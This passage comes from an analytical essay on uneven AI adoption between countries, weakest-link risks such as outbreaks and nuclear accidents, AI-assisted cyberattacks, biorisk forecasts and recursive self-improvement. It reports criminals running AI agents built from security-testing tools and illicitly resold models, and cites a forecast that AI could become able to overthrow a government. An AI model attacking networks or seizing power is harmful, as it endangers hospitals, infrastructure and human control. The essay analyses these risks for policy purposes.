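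|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio between their adoption rates has barely changed. This pattern would appear early on if both were following the same S-curve, with the South a few years behind. We therefore can't yet tell from the figures whether the South is following the North or will level off at a lower rate.

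Individual countries differ much more than the averages do. Use reached 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, while the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The level for any one country is uncertain. Microsoft's figure for the United States in early 2026 was 31%, about half the share in Harvard's survey. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products for devices and internet access, so its estimates are more useful for comparing countries than for measuring use in one of them.

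The gap looks wider in data on how much people use AI. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of 4.57 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which probably exaggerates the difference. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026). Within the United States, by contrast, use was becoming more even across states.

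### Why some countries use less

According to Microsoft, 98% of people in the North and 89% in the South have electricity, but a connection does not guarantee a steady supply. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2023 that close to a billion people in poorer countries relied on clinics or hospitals with unreliable electricity or none.

Internet access accounts for more of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. If the South matched the North's level of access and the same share of its internet users took up AI as now, 21% of its people would have used AI in early 2026 instead of 15%. That would close almost half the gap, though the calculation is rough because Microsoft's estimates already include an adjustment for internet access.

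Researchers at Oxford University found AI data centres in only about 30 countries in 2025. People in other countries can rent computing power from abroad, which works well for most purposes. But a health ministry may not be legally allowed to send patient records abroad, and a defence ministry would not want a foreign company to be able to cut off its access.

Language is becoming less of an obstacle to AI adoption, at least for widely written languages. On a test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and one from 2024 scored 9 points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft thinks such improvements helped drive rapid growth in AI use in Japan and South Korea. But developers have far less training text for many of the languages that rural health workers in Africa speak.

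About 70% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48% in the South. Practice with AI also seems to help. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. The difference may exist because disappointed users left, but if practice explains it, latecomers could gain that practice fairly quickly.

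Income matters too, though perhaps not equally at every income level. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a 1% increase in income per person went with a 0.7% increase in Claude use per person, which implies about five times as much use in a country ten times as rich. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income did not explain the differences in use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

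Export controls affect fewer countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and sanctions bar them from North Korea. A January 2025 rule would have restricted sales to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Even that rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, more than most health ministries or utilities could afford.

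### Having a model and being able to use it

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without the developer's help. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes DeepSeek's growth in Africa, where the free Chinese chatbot, which has open weights, has gained users. The largest open models need a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, but cloud companies rent such servers by the hour, and smaller models run on a laptop.

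Institutions take much longer to become able to use AI. A ministry that wants to use a model to spot outbreaks needs clinics that send in reports, staff who can investigate alerts and money to keep the system running after a donor's pilot ends. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, management and institutions among the constraints, along with electricity and connectivity. It recommends "small AI", affordable tools designed for specific tasks and suited to local languages and needs.

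Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than anywhere else. Students there may be using current models years before their governments rely on one. Comin and Mestieri found the same gap between arrival and widespread use for older technologies.

Some organisations can adopt AI quickly if they already keep useful records. In Burkina Faso, an International Rescue Committee team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to publicise this success in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

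### How countries' protections combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident owns a slice of the coast and builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a neighbour's higher wall does nothing for safety. Hirshleifer used the example to distinguish public goods by how individual contributions, *x*, combine into the protection, *G*, that everyone shares:

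- Weakest link: *G* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as with the sea wall.
- Sum: *G* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, as with cuts in emissions.
- Best shot: *G* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as when one laboratory's vaccine formula can protect everyone.

Suppose nine countries each contribute 90 units to their shared protection and a tenth contributes 20. Protection is 20 if it depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest link), 830 if it is the sum of all contributions, and 90 if it depends on the largest (the best shot). Helping the tenth country reach 30 raises protection by ten in the first two cases and doesn't change it in the third.

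Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than other public goods, because nobody can leave the work to someone else. If one country is too poor to do its part, richer ones gain by paying for it. But governments do not always act on this incentive; the United States, for example, left the WHO in January 2026.

### Late detection of outbreaks

In 2017 Toph Allen and colleagues estimated that new animal diseases are most likely to reach people in tropical forest regions with many mammal species, where people are clearing land. Many of these regions have few laboratories.

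The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, but genetic sequencing later suggested that it had begun in February. *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (Xinhua, 2026) reports 4,209 confirmed cases and 1,916 deaths by 7 August. Health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria or typhoid. *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reports that early tests were also for a more common type of Ebola than the Bundibugyo virus that caused the outbreak. As an illustration, if cases doubled every three weeks, an outbreak would grow about twentyfold in thirteen weeks without detection.

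Anthropic says Claude has sped up part of the response by helping the WHO's Africa office produce its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. But the most damaging delay came before anyone had recognized the outbreak. Software might have detected an unusual number of deaths attributed to malaria if clinics had sent in digital records, though a laboratory would still have had to test for the right virus. allAfrica's *Ebola Epidemic in the DR Congo* (2026) lists insecurity, inaccessible terrain and misinformation as obstacles, and some unpaid health workers went on strike. Faster AI adoption would do little about most of these obstacles.

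Containment also depends less on the weakest participant than the sea wall does. As of August, health workers had quickly identified and contained the Ebola cases found outside the affected region. For a disease to spread worldwide, the country where it starts has to miss it and at least one other country has to fail to contain it. Other countries have a good chance of containing Ebola because it spreads through bodily fluids. They would have much less time to contain a virus that spread through the air before people felt ill, so early detection at the source would matter far more.

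Rich countries miss outbreaks too. Genetic evidence suggests that H5N1 bird flu spread among American dairy cattle for roughly two to four months before laboratories identified it in March 2024, about as long as Ebola went undetected in Congo. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, yet both had high death rates from COVID-19.

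### Emissions from growing economies

Emissions closely fit Hirshleifer's sum, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever people emit it. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, and Africa about 3%. Early adopters of past technologies therefore caused most of the existing problem.

Growth in poorer countries could add to global warming. If 1.2 billion Africans each used another 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, all of it from coal, carbon dioxide emissions would rise by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, less than 3% of the world's present emissions. Over 30 years, that would add about 0.02°C of warming, assuming 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

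Lower-income Asia matters more because India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines together have about 2.4 billion people. If their emissions rose by two tonnes per person a year, this would add about 0.06°C of warming over 30 years. Many of the region's coal power stations are also young and could run for decades.

These countries can benefit from AI's improvements to clean technology without adopting AI themselves. If AI helps a Chinese factory make cheaper solar panels, a household in Nigeria can buy them even if its utility doesn't use AI. This is closer to Hirshleifer's best shot, and countries already benefit this way from ordinary technology. The think tank Ember found that Africa's imports of Chinese solar panels rose by 60% in the year to June 2025, to about 15 gigawatts (GW).

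Utilities become the constraint once a country has a lot of solar power. Vietnam had almost none in 2018 and about 16 GW by the end of 2020, after the government offered generous prices for it. The grid could not carry all of it, so the grid operator had to tell solar farms to produce less. AI that forecasts output and manages batteries could reduce this waste, though Vietnam would still need more power lines. A utility that adopted such AI slowly would therefore waste more solar power than it had to.

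### Nuclear rivals with unequal AI

A nuclear war could begin with a mistake in any of the nine armed states or with a crisis between two of them. Let *p*ᵢ be the annual risk that state *i* starts a war because of a false alarm or accident, and *q*ᵢⱼ the annual risk that a dispute between *i* and *j* turns into one. If these risks are independent, the total annual risk is:

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) × ∏(1 − *q*ᵢⱼ)

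When each state's risk is small, the combined risk is close to their sum. Making the most dangerous state safer helps most, but making any other state safer also helps, whereas with a weakest-link good only improving the weakest member would help. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, though only a few of those pairs are seriously hostile.

In Hirshleifer's three forms, one participant's improvement never makes another less safe, but with weapons this happens often. Better South Korean AI for finding mobile launchers, for example, could give North Korea more reason to fire early, even if the North's own technology did not change. North Korea has no satellites to warn of an attack, and South Korea plans to destroy the North's missiles before launch if a North Korean attack seems imminent. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers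 the country's nuclear command.

Pakistan's average level of AI use is also a poor guide to its nuclear safety. Its air force opened an AI centre in 2020, and China supplies many of its weapons. In March 2022 India, which has a much larger technology industry, accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. AI might have caught the error, but it mattered more that Pakistan, whose air defences tracked the missile, did not fire back.

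The record of the largest nuclear powers gives little reason to assume that better technology makes countries safer. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 occurred in the American and Soviet warning systems, the most advanced of their time.

Leading countries can help a weaker nuclear state without making its weapons more effective. After 2001 the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, according to a 2007 investigation by the *New York Times*. The aid included training and equipment to detect nuclear material. The United States did not share the kind of electronic locks it uses on its own warheads, partly for legal reasons, and Pakistan feared that American equipment might contain hidden controls. An offer of AI for nuclear command, control and communications would probably meet even more suspicion.

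### Can latecomers catch up?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where some countries build advanced AI and others still lack reliable internet access. UNDP also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual economic growth, so poorer countries could grow richer and still fall further behind. A UN panel gave a similar warning, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). Both warnings concern what could happen, since AI has not been in wide use long enough to change national incomes much.

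The poorest countries have the most reason to worry about AI arriving late. World Bank economists found that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of visits to popular generative AI websites in early 2024, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, although they have nearly a tenth of the world's people.

But digital technologies have spread to poor countries far faster than older technologies did, as the WIPO estimates show. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010, and most of the new users had never had a landline. AI can now reach people through the same phones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global.

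Mobile money shows how much leapfrogging can depend on regulators. M-Pesa, which lets people in Kenya send money by text message, started in 2007 and reached about 70% of households within four years. Kenya's central bank let a phone company run it before writing detailed rules. Nigeria's central bank kept phone companies from leading such services for about a decade, and far fewer people used them.

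A government can build on these systems quickly in an emergency. In 2020 Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose poor people for COVID-19 payments, which it sent to their phones. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which selected people by area or occupation. A complete register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one.

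South Africa's disease detection caught up after years of investment, as its scientists built sequencing laboratories for HIV and tuberculosis. In November 2021 they identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and reported it to the WHO within days. Many countries, including the United States and Britain, responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. A government that expects travel bans in response to a report has less reason to buy an AI system that would find the next outbreak sooner.

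## Do the dangers from AI spread faster than the protections?

Criminals have adopted AI for hacking faster than most of their targets have adopted it for defence. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, while thousands of software flaws that AI had found were still unfixed. A similar gap could raise nuclear and pandemic risk above today's level while institutions adapt, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Attackers can do little to worsen climate change, and AI's main direct contribution to it is emissions from data centres.

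### Why attackers can move first

A criminal using AI to break into a hospital's network needs only a model and a target, while the hospital needs several people's approval before it can use AI to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their May 2026 Knight Institute essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their forecast that AI will change the economy slowly therefore doesn't imply that misuse will grow slowly.

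A new AI model puts a hospital in danger from the time criminals start using it until the hospital installs defences against it. If criminals start two months after the model's release and the hospital takes two years, the hospital is vulnerable for 22 months. Halving the hospital's delay would cut that to ten months, but each stronger model starts a new period of danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the harm from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover. Their main example is software that finds flaws automatically. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Google's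 free fuzzing service had helped developers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023.

They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they want AI-assisted security testing for all of them. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. They think restricting powerful models can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up.

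But most of these protections have to spread through the same institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly. Their reply is more convincing where a few companies can protect everyone, for example through automatic browser updates, than for a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

The evidence changed quickly during the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks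 in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

The attackers used software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The resulting agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that some services went down and that in other cases the attackers gained a foothold inside a network.

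The weaknesses were all old, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attackers' use of old weaknesses may explain why officials, who were comparing attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws, saw little change in early November. The attackers were looking for forgotten keys and unprotected connections instead.

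The agency's finding is reassuring for organisations that follow its advice. But experts have recommended most of these precautions for years, many organisations still haven't adopted them, and attackers are using AI to exploit that delay.

Numbers for the rise are scarce. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026). AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but the total doesn't show how many. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026) reports that some security firms cannot keep up with demand, though others disagree that the industry is struggling.

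Good practice may also protect less well against stronger models. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test's designers had planted no flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If the gap reported in Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) holds, defenders would have until about the middle of 2027 to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

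### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people fixed them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026).

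The ledger lists about 4% of the flaws as fixed, though the true share could be higher if maintainers repaired some before anyone updated it. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. The repair protects users only once they install it, and a hospital, for example, may have to wait until it can safely restart the machine. AI can write the repair in minutes, but that doesn't shorten the hospital's wait.

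Attackers never exploit most security flaws. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026). At that rate, the number of exploited flaws still doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

Defenders could respond by letting AI agents make repairs without human approval, but they have good reasons to hesitate. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, explains in its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers mainly face technical problems. An attacker's program can detect at once whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on systems that people are using. A faulty repair could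 shut down the service it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging other uses partly by how easily staff could reverse a mistake. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Martin reports that Chismon thinks such defences are not yet ready for organisations to rely on.

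### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The best-known estimate of how much AI could add to pandemic risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates under various assumptions about AI.

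| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. For this to happen, AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed and stop users from getting round their restrictions. Major economies would also have to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The condition on AI companies looks hard to meet while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

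Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The participants' estimate of a 1.5% annual risk once AI reached that level may not apply to o3, because it also reflected their assumptions about what else would be true of such an AI. They may have expected it to be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

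In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group had completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. Combining the evidence across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling.

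Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey used a different panel and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their initial estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

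AI seems to help beginners much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as those with only the internet. It also cites an analysis arguing that researchers overstate how much hands-on skill holds beginners back.

The laboratory trial is also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. Taken with the 2025 study, this suggests that AI had added little to the annual risk by mid-2025, but that much more helpful models could add between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. A new trial with current models would narrow that range more than another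 survey would.

### Nuclear danger from outside the command system

AI could also raise nuclear risk without entering NC3, for example if leaders act on false information. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, after an invented news story claimed that Israel had threatened it. The hoax didn't need AI. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets treated it as real. Neither fake brought the countries involved close to nuclear war. Governments can check such claims against their own intelligence, and Indian and Pakistani officers used a hotline to agree a ceasefire within days. But a leader with minutes to respond might not have time to check.

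Hackers could also cause alarm without gaining control of a weapon. In October 2010 an American base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The cause was a badly fitted circuit card, but during a crisis officers might have suspected sabotage. Spying on a command network could also be mistaken for preparation for an attack. The autumn's hacking evidence is of little use in judging this danger, because those attacks targeted internet-connected services, and militaries isolate their most sensitive nuclear networks. There is no public record of an AI-assisted breach of such a network.

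The third danger is that a country fears losing its secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This ability usually depends on submarines or mobile missiles that an enemy cannot find. AI that searches satellite images and sonar recordings might make them easier to find, though it can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. As with "left of launch" operations, a government that feared losing its second strike might prepare to fire early, even if the rival's AI worked badly. However, Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding, through better decoys and deception.

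These arguments rest on plausible reasoning and on incidents in which AI played little or no part in the danger. That is enough to justify precautions such as tested hotlines, but not to estimate the added annual risk.

### When defenders move first

Banks adopted AI before most fraudsters did. In the early 1990s they began using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to spot payments made with stolen cards. They had records of millions of transactions, they bore much of the cost of fraud, and they could correct a wrongly refused payment with a phone call. A hospital defending its network has few of these advantages, because successful break-ins are rarer than card fraud and a mistaken shutdown could harm patients.

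Attackers lose much of their advantage when they need a large organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy and poor management held back the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. A state programme that adopts AI may face security clearances, rival departments and cautious officials, just as a health ministry does. A military that wants to track submarines with AI also needs sensors, ships and years of trials.

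Chan and colleagues expect AI's benefits to vary by type of attacker. Lone attackers gain information but still lack practical skills, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they already have experts, though a small improvement could matter more in a programme with advanced laboratories. The adoption gap is therefore widest for small groups that work entirely digitally, which is why it has appeared first in hacking.

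Protection can also spread quickly if it depends on only a few organisations. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen every order could take effect long before most hospitals had adopted AI. But laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so the law would also have to cover the companies that sell those machines.

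## Could advanced AI get round slow institutions?

AI could soon supply much of the knowledge and labour that institutions provide, and robots might later build more of the equipment. Legal authority is harder to replace, because someone has to grant it, seize it or make it irrelevant. More capable AI could shorten the wait for a grid connection or a vaccine while people stay in control. It could take over decisions about nuclear weapons only if a government gave up or lost control of them.

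### Why AI might not follow electricity

Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and the work. AI could do much of the redesign that its own adoption requires. Suppose a hospital keeps its laboratory results in a thirty-year-old database, and a software company would need a year to connect it to a new outbreak-detection system. An AI agent could read the old code, write a program to translate the records, run both systems on last year's data and correct any mismatches, perhaps within days. It could then teach each nurse the new procedure and rewrite any step that kept causing mistakes.

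AI could also act as a worker instead of a tool. People have to change how they work to use a new tool, whereas a new employee fills an existing job. A utility hiring a planning engineer already has a salary, a manager and a list of duties for the post, so an AI that could do the whole job would require little reorganisation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the disagreement over this argument the "diffusion crux". Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers at the think tank RAND checked and revised it. It examines how quickly artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, would transform the economy and society. Those who expect rapid diffusion think AGI would solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job,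 which today's AI does poorly. Others expect regulation, legal liability, public opposition and a shortage of factories to slow its spread however capable it is.

Current data do little to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had sped them up. They also cite a Danish study that found AI had almost no effect on the labour market by early 2024. Both results fit slow diffusion but also the early part of a J-curve, and neither study involved an AI that could do a whole job.

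The review also mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. This 69-year gap is better evidence of how much wording affects forecasts than of how slowly AI will spread. Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes the time needed for economic deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

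### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important way for AI to break the historical pattern would be to improve itself. If AI instantly did a fraction *f* of AI research work, and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would run 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed, and automating 90% would raise it tenfold. Faster research would produce AI that could automate more of the work.

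Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model of this feedback in 2023. His median estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it in about three years. But he counted AI as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably hand it over with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The model therefore assumes quick integration for the tasks it counts and cannot show when a health ministry's tasks would qualify.

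METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

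METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's review also says that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

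AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from better software. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a simple model:

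software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour if there is no extra computing power for experiments. Cotra allows for four to nine times, then settles on roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the staff may be overestimating, as did the programmers who thought AI had made them faster.

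Anthropic has also integrated AI very quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports the company's finding that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An organisation can evidently hand over important work to AI within months. But Anthropic makes the AI, its staff can often check the results quickly, and it needs no regulator's permission to change how it does research.

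AI is weaker at work that is hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that require judgment when they updated METR's capability estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

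Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that this need not last. AI research has many measures that computers can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Progress on those measures has so far produced models that are better at most other things too. This is a good reason to expect AI's judgment to improve eventually, but outbreak investigations and nuclear crises provide far less feedback to learn from.

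### How far apart the forecasts are

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can sustain the feedback when the supply of computers and data is roughly fixed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

The argument depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same computers can run. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months when *r* is 2. When *r* is 0.7, they take about 16 and 22 months, so progress keeps slowing instead of exploding. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to rule out either case.

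The table compares their forecasts with Patel's own, those from the 2023 survey, and one by Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
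| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

Even on Erdil's forecast, full automation would arrive before the United States plans to retire some of its current nuclear equipment. The survey is also old, and forecasters have since tended to underestimate AI. But most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and institutions may take longer to rely on it.

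Faster AI progress can even lengthen the integration delay. Suppose a utility will not be ready to rely on AI to run its grid until 2040. If capable AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2034, the delay grows from six years to nine, and the utility's customers are no safer in the meantime.

### Robots and an industrial explosion

AI could help utilities and other institutions get ready sooner by speeding up physical production. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describe how this could happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers through phones or headsets, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the stock of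 robots and factories could double about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

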